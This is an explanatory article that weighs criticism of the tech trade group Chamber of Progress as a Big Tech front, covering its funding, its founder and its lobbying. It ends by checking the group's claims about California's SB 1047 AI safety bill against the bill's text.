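# Is Chamber of Progress a Big Tech front? The criticism, the replies and its influence on AI law

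## What Chamber of Progress is and what its critics accuse it of

Chamber of Progress is an American trade group that lobbies on technology policy and describes itself as center-left. Technology companies including Google and Amazon fund it. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, incorporated it in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021. It works on issues including antitrust, self-driving cars, online speech and artificial intelligence. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models.

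Critics, most of them on the left, call Chamber of Progress a front for Big Tech. The group replies that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. That doesn't fully address the accusation, because companies can get the positions they want from a group they fund without having a vote. A lobby can also do exactly what its funders want without hiding who they are. So it matters who set the group up, who funds it, and what it tells people about both.

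### The founder and the intended audience

Kovacevich began as a Democratic aide in Congress, working for Senator Joe Lieberman and for Representative Cal Dooley, the founding chairman of the New Democrat Coalition, a bloc of moderate, business-friendly House Democrats. He was also on the coalition's founding staff in the 1990s, according to Sludge's *House Dem Celebrates the Launch of a Big Tech Lobbying Group* (2021). He then spent 12 years on Google's public policy team. There he managed the company's strategy during the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust investigation of 2011 to 2013, which ended largely in Google's favor, as MediaPost reported in *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*.

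Critics rely heavily on one episode from those years. In 2011, Sludge recounted, Kovacevich worked behind the scenes with a law and economics center at George Mason University to get commission staff and congressional aides to a conference on internet search and advertising law. Google gave the center $762,000 in that period, and the center published papers arguing that Google had not broken the law. The episode is not evidence about Chamber of Progress, which did not exist yet, but it does explain why people were suspicious of a new Google-funded organization led by Kovacevich, since Google had benefited in 2011 from arguments made under a university's name.

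After leaving Google, he ran North American government relations for the scooter company Lime until January 2021. Both companies were among the new group's first funders.

The group courted Democrats from the start. Its launch press release quoted Representative Ami Bera of California, the New Democrat Coalition's vice chair for outreach, who said New Democrats were "excited to work with the Chamber of Progress." Sludge thought it unusual for a sitting member of Congress to provide a quote for an industry lobby's launch. The timing made sense because Democrats had just taken the White House and the Senate, and many of them wanted to break up or regulate the companies funding the group. The group's first campaign was for federal voting rights bills. Kovacevich also promised work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change, alongside the industry's usual subjects, such as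 competition law and Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In 2022 the group gave $10,000 to the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to state legislatures.

Chamber of Progress's stated mission at launch was to be a "tech industry coalition devoted to a progressive society, economy, workforce, and consumer climate." The wording has changed slightly since. *Chamber of Progress*, its profile in National Law Review, describes it as a "center-left tech industry policy coalition" and "not just another business group." In its reply to a report by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory on social media lobbying, Chamber of Progress (2026) used nearly the same sentence without the word "industry," though it mentioned its corporate partners in the next paragraph.

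### Who pays, and how much

The group calls the companies that fund it partners. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* has the fullest list from the launch: Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Getaround, Lime, Waymo, Wing, Zillow and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. PYMNTS adds the food delivery company Grubhub. Three of these fourteen companies, Google, Waymo and Wing, belong to Alphabet. Apple, Lyft, Nuro, StubHub and Turo joined later.

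Google was still funding Chamber of Progress as of 2025, although some recent summaries of the group's funding leave it out. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists the politically active groups that get the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team, including Chamber of Progress. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists Chamber of Progress among the organizations that received $10,000 or more from the company's public policy office that year. Waymo was apparently still a partner in the autumn of 2025, when Chamber of Progress congratulated "our partners" on their expansion to London in a social media post.

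Chamber of Progress's relationship with Meta, Facebook's parent company, is less clear. Meta publishes a long list of groups it worked with in 2025, and Chamber of Progress isn't on it. But Meta calls the list "representative," so the omission is only weak evidence that the two didn't work together.

Google and Amazon are the funders most relevant to the debate over AI law. Both train large AI models and have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, another leading developer, so rules for AI developers directly affect their businesses but not Zillow's.

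The amount each company pays is not public. The group's policy is not to disclose it, Google's list has no amounts, and Amazon's gives only the $10,000 minimum. The totals come from the group's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress* collects.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Kovacevich's base compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.15 million | $0 | none listed |
| 2021 | $10.6 million | $6.2 million | $369,935 |
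| 2022 | $29.9 million | $24.2 million | $455,593 |
| 2023 | $8.7 million | $6.5 million | $472,780 |
| 2024 | $9.7 million | $8.2 million | $524,064 |

Nearly all the revenue since 2022 appears on the line for program services, where business leagues commonly enter their members' dues.

Revenue was unusually high in 2022, when it almost tripled, and then fell by more than two thirds. Very little of the extra money went on staff. The group had 18 employees that year and spent about $1.6 million on salaries. According to the copy of the return in Intellispect's *Chamber Of Progress*, $10.9 million went to Penta Group for public affairs consulting and $6.8 million to Beekeeper Group for communications, advocacy and digital marketing. Together, the two contractors received nearly three quarters of the group's spending. Congress was considering antitrust bills against the largest platforms at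 the time. The obvious guess is that the money was related to those bills, but the descriptions on the return are too generic to confirm it.

Formally, an unpaid board governs Chamber of Progress. Its first members were Maura Corbett, who runs a communications firm; Julie Samuels, who heads the New York industry group Tech:NYC; and Marvin Ammori, a lawyer who had advised Google and Apple. By 2022 Ammori was no longer listed, and Randall Rothenberg and Hillary Brill had joined. The group's tax return for that year lists each outside director as working 15 minutes a week. Directors who spend so little time on the group are unlikely to be steering it on anyone's behalf, or to be much of a check on a chief executive who wants to keep funders happy.

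### Trade associations, front groups and astroturfing

Chamber of Progress is a trade association, a group that companies fund to promote their shared interests. Like most US trade associations, it is a 501(c)(6) organization, named for the part of the tax code that exempts business leagues from income tax. These organizations may make lobbying their main activity and do not have to publicly disclose their funders.

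A front group presents itself as independent but serves a sponsor, and it hides or plays down that sponsor's control or interest. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making a sponsor's campaign look like spontaneous public support.

The American tobacco industry had examples of each. Cigarette makers ran a trade association, the Tobacco Institute. In 1993 Philip Morris and a public relations firm set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which posed as an independent voice on scientific standards. Philip Morris also paid to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which posed as a movement of ordinary smokers. The Tobacco Institute was no less partisan than the other two, but people knew it spoke for the industry.

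An openly funded lobby can argue for its funders on every question without being a front. It can still astroturf, for example by paying someone to fabricate letters from constituents. Chamber of Progress's 2022 payments for "advocacy" and a staff member's 2023 title, which covered digital strategy and grassroots mobilization, are reasons to ask whether it has astroturfed. Neither is evidence that it has, because groups that organize real supporters hire the same kinds of firms and use the same job titles. Evidence would be something like signatories who never agreed to sign, or advertisements that left out the sponsor's name.

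### Four separate claims

The charge that Chamber of Progress is a Big Tech front combines at least four claims: that its funders control its positions, that it hides whom it serves, that its progressive causes are a cover, and that the cover misleads lawmakers. Any of them could be true while the others are false. If its funders controlled its positions but it did not hide whom it serves, it would be an ordinary trade association rather than a front.

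Critics and Kovacevich tend to give different accounts of who founded Chamber of Progress. Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the large platforms, says in its 2023 report *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* that Amazon, Facebook and Google founded it. In the launch coverage, Kovacevich was the founder and the companies were backers. The tax returns don't show which account is right, but they do show that Chamber of Progress received about $150,000 before the end of 2020, months before its public launch.

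The best evidence of control would be a position that the group changed because a funder asked, or a text that a company drafted and the group published as its own. Agreement between the group and its funders is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they would also agree if Kovacevich simply believed what he says and sought out companies that liked it. Disagreement with a single partner isn't strong evidence of independence either. The partners compete with one another, so almost any position will annoy one of them, and a stand against that one may only mean that the others wanted it. A stand that cost most of the large funders money would be a good deal stronger evidence.

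Funders can also have influence without a formal vote, since they can always stop paying. On its *Transparency* page, Google says it respects "the independence and agency of trade associations," but it reserves the right to end all payments to any group that spends Google's money on political expenditures. That condition concerns election money rather than policy. Amazon is more open about what it expects. It says many of the organizations it supports "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company," and that it may not agree with all their positions but expects its support to advance its interests. Chamber of Progress does have some protection against losing a funder. It ended 2024 with $14 million in net assets, enough for about twenty months at that year's rate of spending, so it could survive losing a large partner for a while, though that doesn't show it would be willing to risk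 it.

A group's presence on a company's funding list shows only that the company paid it. Google's list includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress, and hardly anyone thinks Google runs all three.

Concealment is easier to check, because it concerns what the group has said in public. Tech Oversight Project lists Chamber of Progress among its examples of Amazon-backed groups, many of which, it argues, pushed the company's line "while appearing to maintain independence." Undisclosed funders would support that charge, as would testimony or advertising that gave lawmakers and voters no hint of industry money. Naming its partners would count against the charge, as would regularly identifying itself as an industry group. Its record on naming partners is fairly good. Coverage of its launch named the companies, and in mid-2024 the main menu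 of its website, as seen on Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources* page, had an entry for partners. The amounts remain secret. Even when the website discloses the funding, people who hear the group's message may never look there, and a reader of an opinion article can learn little from the name "Chamber of Progress." The same is true of campaigns with their own names, such as Generate & Create, which the group runs on AI and copyright, though its staff profiles openly describe that campaign as the group's.

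The claim that the group's progressive causes are a cover is the hardest to test because it is about motive. The effort the group puts into those causes is a reasonable proxy. Critics would have a stronger case if the group put out a statement on voting rights but spent its money and its lobbyists' time on antitrust and liability, or if its causes faded once Democrats lost power in Washington. Sustained spending on those causes would be evidence against the claim, especially if the money went to something the group's partners disliked. The tax returns are little help, because a business league does not have to break down its spending by program.

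Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "progressive," which evidence about the group's conduct cannot settle. "If you think progressive means reflexively anti-business, we probably won't agree," Kovacevich told MediaPost at the launch. Someone who came up through the New Democrat Coalition could sincerely hold that view, but a critic who thinks progressive politics must include breaking up Amazon will see it as camouflage.

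The remaining claim, that the cover works on lawmakers, confuses influence with deception. Bera's launch quote shows that a Democrat on the House science committee welcomed the group. It does not show that the group had fooled him, because the press release that quoted him also named the companies behind the group. Evidence of deception would be lawmakers who relied on the group as an independent progressive voice and thought differently of its arguments once they learned who funded it. Lawmakers who dismissed it as an industry lobby from the first day would be evidence against deception. Evidence of influence would be a bill that changed, or a vote or veto that went the other way, for reasons traceable to this group rather than to the many other lobbies making the same case.

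## The evidence for and against calling it a front

Critics called Chamber of Progress a front on the day it launched, March 29, 2021. The American Economic Liberties Project, which wants to break up the largest technology companies, accused the group in *Latest Big Tech Front Group Admits Plans To Trick Lawmakers* (2021) of trying to prevent break-ups by "trading political favors." The project's executive director, Sarah Miller, said the companies had "long co-opted social justice language to camouflage their intentions." The headline is stronger than the evidence in the release, which is that Kovacevich told Morning Consult, a news and polling company, that the group would begin by supporting voting rights bills. He may have had cynical reasons for starting there, but he told reporters about the plan openly.

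Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Internet Accountability Project, also used the label, telling The Washington Times (2021) that Democrats should refuse to meet with "this anti-progress Big Tech front group." Neither Miller nor Davis distinguished between a group controlled by its funders, one that hides its funders and one that fakes its politics. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

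### Control without a vote

Kovacevich usually answers questions about control by saying that the companies pay but have no seat on the board and no vote on policy. Since 2021 the group has also stated that they have no veto. The critics quoted here don't claim that the group breaks this rule.

His reason for adopting it, that a group without vetoes could fight harder, is less reassuring. Kovacevich explained it in January 2022 to two advisers at the consultancy Brunswick, one of them a former Facebook communications executive. He complained, according to Frost and Lagana's *Adam Kovacevich*, that company representatives ran several of the trade associations he had belonged to and vetoed one another until the associations became ineffective. He told companies he wanted them "70% thrilled" to have "an effective bulldog for you" and "30% begrudgingly tolerant of the rest."

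The rule frees the group from any one company's objections, but the companies' interests can still influence it. Kovacevich also said he wanted partners with "a policy or political target on their back," or ones struggling to get into a market. He said companies with neither problem often urge a trade association not to take risks. If a group recruits companies because they are in political trouble and promises to fight for them, it will mostly take their side without a vote, since its chief executive knows why they joined.

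The lack of a veto could help the largest funders. Kovacevich said some small partners "don't care about the anti-trust issues at all." If partners voted, those companies could hold back a campaign that mainly benefited Amazon and Google. Instead, the group decides for itself, and the biggest payers probably get extra attention, though it is impossible to judge how much while the payments are secret. The no-vote rule would do little to protect the group's independence if one company supplied a third of the budget, but a good deal more if twenty companies paid similar amounts.

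The closest thing to inside evidence is an email that Politico obtained in April 2021. In it, a member of Google's public affairs staff asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress and mentioned that Google was in "regular communication" with the group. Politico called the relationship "fairly cozy." That seems right, and it can't have helped a former Google executive present the month-old group as independent. But funders normally talk to their trade groups, and helping to fill a vacancy is very different from choosing a policy.

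A clear case of the group opposing its funders would be stronger evidence than the rule. Chamber of Progress implies that such cases exist. In a June 2021 statement on antitrust bills, it said it remained true to its principles "even when our partners disagree." Kay Jebelli, its senior director for Europe, used the same words in the group's February 2026 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory. Neither statement gives an example. Jebelli went on to argue that the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act would add rules where existing law already applies, a position that is unlikely to upset a large platform.

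Some apparent examples of the group acting against its partners' interests are weak. The June 2021 statement called more funding for antitrust enforcers "relatively uncontroversial" at a time when enforcers were suing Google and Facebook. But even the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had recently supported more resources for the antitrust agencies, according to The Washington Times. Chamber of Progress also criticized Tesla for marketing its cars as self-driving, but Tesla wasn't a partner and its rival Waymo was. The best candidate is the group's support for a higher corporate tax rate, discussed below.

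### Engine and Next Gen

Two other efforts backed by Google disclosed less about their funding. Engine is a nonprofit that presents itself as the voice of technology startups. In 2018 The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google* described a report by the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, which argued that Engine was a Google sock puppet. All three founders had worked at Google, and guests replied to the invitation for Engine's kickoff party at a Google employee's work address. Google listed Engine among the groups it funded. Engine named some of its other backers but would not name all of them or give exact amounts.

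A large company has an obvious reason to want such an ally. Rick Lane, a former lobbyist who had helped activists fight Google over Section 230, told The Intercept that saying a bill will hurt Google and Amazon is "not going to get you far." Saying it will hurt startups can be more persuasive. Chamber of Progress has less of that advantage, if any, because it says it speaks for the tech industry.

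Engine was less open about its ties than Chamber of Progress, but it could name a time it broke with its funder, Google, which Chamber of Progress cannot do. In 2014 Engine endorsed strict federal regulation of broadband providers to protect net neutrality, while Google was more muted and Google's trade group, the Internet Association, refused to endorse it. Campaign for Accountability, which accused Engine, had a disclosure problem too, because it received major funding from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. Oracle said it had nothing to do with the report.

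Google's Next Gen Policy Leaders program was much harder for outsiders to see. Tech Transparency Project, which Campaign for Accountability runs, reported in 2022 that Google had brought together more than 80 people of color working in policy, law, communications and activism, and had given them talking points that defended Section 230 in the language of racial justice. Google's website didn't mention the program. According to an internal presentation, members had met congressional offices and policymakers 360 times over two and a half years and published at least 106 written works on tech policy. The investigators could not verify those figures. They found no sign that members had to follow the company's line, and a few members said Google had not influenced them. But they did find members arguing for Section 230 in public without mentioning Google, so their audiences had no way of knowing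 about the connection.

Chamber of Progress is more open than that. Chamber of Progress (2021) called itself a "tech industry coalition" in the opening sentence of even its first release on voting rights, which said little about technology. The release didn't list the group's partners, so readers would have learned that the tech industry backed the group but not that Amazon and Google did. That is a real gap in disclosure, but a much smaller one than in the Next Gen case.

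The three groups have had people in common. Julie Samuels and Marvin Ammori, two of Chamber of Progress's first three directors, both sat on Engine's six-member board in 2018. Alejandro Roark was on a 2020 list of Next Gen participants and sat on Chamber of Progress's advisory board in 2021. These links help explain why critics see one Google network under several names. But they don't make Chamber of Progress's funding any less public, and Tech Transparency Project itself described the group as a trade association and named its main funders.

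Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, objected to the name in August 2021, telling Fast Company that the group was really "the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce" and that "at least the Chamber of Commerce has a real name." She had a point, but her remark also shows that the name hadn't fooled her. Representative Bera had an obvious reason to welcome the group, because a business lobby was a natural ally for the New Democrats. Mother Jones' *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan* (2021) quotes part of his launch statement, in which he described them as the "largest caucus of pro-growth Members in Congress."

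### What its positions cost the companies

Most of the critics question the group's sincerity more than its disclosure. Mother Jones described its apparent strategy as supporting parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation. Miller told the magazine that it was "clearly kind of an astroturf group," but astroturfing means faking public support, and she was describing an attempt to head off break-ups. Jane Chung of the consumer group Public Citizen, in an April 2021 interview with the media watchdog FAIR, called the group's talk of democracy reform and income equality "sleight of hand." Mike Lux of American Family Voices, a progressive advocacy group, told Mother Jones there was no evidence that tech companies would put "any energy or money or muscle or attention" into progressive causes.

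Lux's version is the most useful because it can be checked. On voting rights, the group announced its support for the For the People Act, signed a letter backing the John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act, and declared its opposition to more than 250 state bills. None of this affected how its partners make money. Kovacevich told Mother Jones that the group would pursue its broader progressive goals through steps like hosting events and issuing op-eds, which apply little political pressure. Its interest in those goals did continue after the launch. In November 2022, Chamber of Progress wrote to two congressional committees asking them to investigate anti-abortion charges at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, though writing a letter also takes little effort.

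Supporting voting rights carried some political risk. The group said in its release that Republican legislators were restricting voting to "maintain power," and Republicans were already attacking the same companies over content moderation. Dan Gainor of the conservative Media Research Center told The Washington Times that the more openly Big Tech pushed a leftist agenda, "the more it will unify the right against them." He believed the industry's leftism was real and that the group was "ripping off their mask of neutrality." Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur who had written a book attacking corporate progressivism, took the opposite view on Fox News the next day. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative database of advocacy groups, he said the group was "blowing woke smoke" to deceive the public about its true aims.

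When its funders had money at stake, the group took their side and worked harder. In June 2021, members of a House subcommittee proposed antitrust bills that would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. In a statement, Kovacevich warned of bans on Amazon Basics batteries, Apple's Find My Phone tool and Google Maps in Google search results. The group also published a post on 15 "conveniences" that the bills would supposedly ban, and argued in an explainer that one bill would hobble content moderation. When Klobuchar proposed a similar bill in the Senate, Chamber of Progress said it "takes a hammer to tech products that consumers love." Kovacevich later disputed her claim that it wouldn't kill Amazon Prime, but his argument was narrower than before. According to Chamber of Progress's summary of the coverage, the bill contained no explicit ban but would "undercut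 important components" of free two-day shipping.

This campaign is the closest match to what the critics describe. One of the group's arguments, aimed at Democrats, was that the House bills could make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech and disinformation. It supported a position that Amazon and Google had clear commercial reasons to hold. The technology industry was also divided. Kovacevich told Frost and Lagana that the push for the nondiscrimination bill came from Yelp, Spotify, Match and Tile, companies with complaints against the big platforms. A tech coalition could have sided with them. He defended his choice on principle, saying that marketplaces should be able to set their own rules "even if that's disruptive to a downstream player," and pointed out that half the country had an Amazon Prime account.

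The group opposed California's Assembly Bill 5, which made many independent contractors employees, and praised Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that exempted app-based drivers. Uber, DoorDash and Instacart, which are all partners of the group, had the most to gain from the exemption. According to InfluenceWatch, Kovacevich blamed "purists within organized labor" for Assembly Bill 5 in a March 2021 post and dismissed criticism of the $200 million that gig companies had spent on Proposition 22.

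The statement on the union vote at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, is harder to explain as technology policy. On April 9, 2021, less than two weeks after the launch, officials announced that workers had rejected a union by 1,798 votes to 738. Vice's *World’s Most Powerful Tech Companies Celebrate Bessemer Union Loss* quoted Kovacevich calling Bessemer "a progressive success story" because workers there already had what a union would have sought. He said unions can help when employers treat workers unfairly, but Amazon's employees had "clearly said that isn't the case in Bessemer." Union representatives said Amazon had intimidated workers, which the company denied. It is much less usual for a center-left Democrat to celebrate a union's defeat on the day of the count than to think a particular workplace doesn't need one, and Amazon was the only partner with a direct stake in the vote.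 The group later deleted its tweet about the result.

### The corporate tax increase

The group's position on corporate tax doesn't fit this pattern. In April 2021 it supported President Biden's plan to raise the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent to pay for infrastructure. A company with $10 billion in taxable profit could have owed up to $700 million more a year. Other business lobbies opposed the plan. The US Chamber of Commerce called it "dangerously misguided," Fortune (2021) reported, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, said higher taxes would make American companies less competitive.

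A pure front for its funders' financial interests would have had little reason to support a higher tax rate. But Amazon, one of its most important funders, had already made the position safe. Potoroaca noted in *Tech companies including Amazon, Google, and Uber say they agree* that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had publicly supported an increase. Potoroaca also mentioned speculation that Amazon and the other partners would gain from the infrastructure spending and lose little to the tax. Kovacevich's explanation, which could also be true, was that better infrastructure would create more opportunities for everyone.

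The support also seems to have taken the group little effort. In an announcement, it called the plan a "deal" that the industry could accept and agreed with Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen that countries shouldn't compete by cutting taxes. It did much more on antitrust, where it produced posts, explainers and rebuttals. The announcement also didn't commit the companies to anything. Leddy reported in *Tech Group Lays Out Tax Reform Priorities* that in March 2025 TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, urged Congress to keep the rate at 21 percent. Companies that belong to several trade associations can let one express support for higher taxes while another lobbies to keep them low. The tax position is still the best evidence that Chamber of Progress will say things its funders might dislike, but it doesn't show that the group will fight them.

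### Whether Kovacevich means it

Kovacevich says his critics define "progressive" too narrowly. At the launch he told The Hill that "we care about progressive goals, and we're not reflexively anti-business," and told MediaPost he wanted "a healthy debate about what it means to be progressive." In 2022 he told Frost and Lagana that no more than a third of Democratic voters were "latte liberals" who think new technology is predatory, but that this group dominated journalism and political staffing. He wanted to mobilize two other groups against their influence: satisfied urban and suburban customers of companies like Amazon and Uber, and voters, often Black or Hispanic, who were wary of tech but wanted the jobs.

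Someone who says this in a published interview isn't hiding his opposition to the party's left. The group has been less candid in its branding. It said it was devoted to a "progressive society," and Kovacevich's biography quoted a description of him as "a significant voice in the progressive movement." The Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024) mocked that line and called the group a version of the Chamber of Commerce with "a progressive facade." The project campaigns against corporate influence in government and was itself in a dispute with Kovacevich, who had accused it of having "torpedoed Biden nominees with business experience."

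Kovacevich and the Revolving Door Project disagreed about the direction of the Democratic Party. In October 2024 Kovacevich argued that a Harris administration would need appointees with corporate backgrounds. According to the project, after Harris lost he blamed Biden's staff, left-wing campaign workers and opponents of cryptocurrency, and held up Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat friendly to the industry, as a model. The project replied that Harris had lost despite her close ties to the industry, including a brother-in-law who was Uber's chief legal officer. Neither side showed that business policy had decided the election. Kovacevich's case suited his funders, but he kept making it to Democrats after they had lost the White House, which he may have done out of conviction or because it was his job. The project pointed out that the industry already had plenty of influence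 among Republicans and needed someone to talk to the other party.

The Revolving Door Project also cited his donation to Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, and his friendship with Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, whom he had also supported. The donation seems at odds with Chamber of Progress's first campaign, which was on voting rights, because Jordan was a leading ally of Donald Trump in disputing the 2020 election. But corporate lobbyists often give to both parties, and a friendship is weak evidence of who sets a trade group's policy.

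Another of the Revolving Door Project's examples works against its argument. The project wrote that reading Kovacevich's history would ruin "the illusion that he's pursuing what he genuinely believes is right." Boyle (2024), in *The Harris Campaign Doesn't Need Adam Kovacevich's Advice*, recalled that as a Harvard student Kovacevich successfully fought a grape boycott that unions had organized, and that he still boasted about it in his work biography. His family owned a non-union grape farm, so he wasn't neutral. But he fought the boycott years before he worked for Google or took money from Amazon, which suggests that his views on unions were already his own.

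## Whether its claims about California's SB 1047 were accurate

Chamber of Progress argued against SB 1047 mainly in a letter to the state Senate in March 2024, on a campaign web page that summer, and in the coalition letter of August 27. Legislators kept amending the bill, so a claim that was accurate in March could be wrong by August.

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024 to stop very large AI models from helping to cause a catastrophe. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered at least that much damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other threats of similar severity.

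The original text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would be capable, or nearly capable, of such harm. If it could, it had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it was still allowed to train the model, but it needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, and it had to test the model after training. It could not train or release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

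The final text was looser. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) summarized it shortly before Governor Newsom's veto, developers had to take reasonable care, follow a safety protocol of their own design, publish a redacted copy and undergo a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines started at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training.

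| | February text | June 5 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Chamber of Progress published about it | March letter | Campaign page | Coalition letter |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 computing operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | The same, plus modifications costing over $10 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, or take precautions | "Reasonable assurance," or take precautions | "Reasonable care" |
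| Penalty for lying to the state | Perjury | Perjury | Civil liability |

### "Every conceivable harm"

In a March 11 letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones," including harms caused by other people using the model. The February text was still current then, because legislators first amended the bill on March 20, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

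The claim was wrong. To support it, the group quoted a clause about dangerous capabilities that appear only after outside experts modify a model, but left out the list of catastrophes in the preceding paragraph, to which the clause refers. The experts were testers, people "intending to demonstrate those abilities." The bill also counted a risk as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognized testing body, had already identified it, which is very different from the "ever-more-fantastical games of 'what if'" that the group described.

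Chamber of Progress was more accurate when it said that ruling out these capabilities before training looked "effectively impossible." The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the April hearing, also said that most developers probably couldn't do it. But the group's further warning that the provision would bring development of covered models "to a halt" doesn't follow, because a developer who couldn't rule out the danger could still train the model with precautions. The committee made this point in reply to other opponents, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. It also conceded that some of the bill's language was "arguably overly vague."

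### Prison for perjury

Chamber of Progress warned on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that developers risked prison. The page is undated, but it quotes wording that legislators added to the bill on June 5. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that the group launched an online petition against the bill in the week of June 17.

The group correctly said that the bill required a "certification under penalty of perjury" and that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. It then said that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome of anyone's future use of their model, "an impossible task that, if not met, could result in being charged with perjury."

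The last step misdescribes the crime. The June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let a developer claim an exemption from most of the duties if it certified its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer without an exemption had to certify its compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury. But Brookings explained that a perjury conviction in California requires that a person willfully stated something they knew to be false. Suppose a company tested a model, found nothing dangerous and certified that, and criminals later used the model to do $600 million of damage. The company would have been wrong, and perhaps careless, but nobody would have committed perjury. It would have been perjury if the tests had found the danger and an executive had signed the certification anyway.

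Senator Wiener gave the same answer on July 1, writing to the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and said that incorrect predictions about a model's performance weren't either. He did not mention Chamber of Progress, though its claim was nearly identical. On its page, the group dismissed "complaints from Sen. Wiener" and insisted that the bill's text was clear. The text did contain a perjury clause, which Wiener hadn't denied, but he had said that it threatened only people who lied on purpose.

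The group also left out parts of the bill that weakened its case:

- It said developers "must affirm" that a model had no hazardous capability. The exemption was optional, and the bill asked for "reasonable assurance," which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty."
- It did not mention that a developer who made an honest mistake about the exemption would still count as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. This clause was missing in February, but it was in the bill by the April hearing. It would not have helped a developer who discovered the mistake later.

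To illustrate the danger, the group quoted Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, who imagined a hacker using a chatbot to polish a phishing email before attacking a wastewater plant. Ball thought the AI company might face a perjury investigation and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But the bill counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model, and the hacker in Ball's example wrote all the malicious code himself. A cyberattack also had to do at least $500 million of damage to count. Even if a model met both conditions, its developer would have had to lie about that to commit perjury.

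A better argument was the worry, which Brookings noted among some critics, that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company. Even an honest executive might fear that when swearing to a judgment about a poorly understood technology. Legislators later replaced the clause with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. An August 23 letter from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and other industry groups listed perjury among the concerns that recent amendments had "touched on." The coalition letter that Chamber of Progress signed four days later left perjury out.

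### Startups and incumbents

Chamber of Progress argued in March that the bill favored the largest companies. Most of the bill's duties did not apply to "derivative models," meaning copies or modified versions of existing models, and products that combine a model with other software. The group said this would lead to fewer new models from "upstart" developers and entrench the incumbents.

The companies most likely to train a model above the threshold from scratch were the incumbents, not newcomers as this argument implies. Startups mostly build on other companies' models, and the bill exempted that work. On its page, the group described frontier models as tools that startups use "to build the next great application." Such an application would have been a derivative model, the category that the group said large companies favored.

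Still, the claim had some basis in March, because the February text had no cost threshold. Only a handful of companies could then afford 10^26 operations, but computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $12.5 million in 2030, and the bill would still have covered it. The bill would also have covered a startup that matched such a model's performance with a cheaper method. Wiener later wrote that several amendments, including the $100 million minimum, were meant to avoid covering startups. The group's campaign page quoted the June 5 text, which included that minimum, but still said the bill "discriminates against AI startup developers."

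By then a second legislative committee was contradicting the claim. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June 18 hearing, listed Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. The committee wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models."

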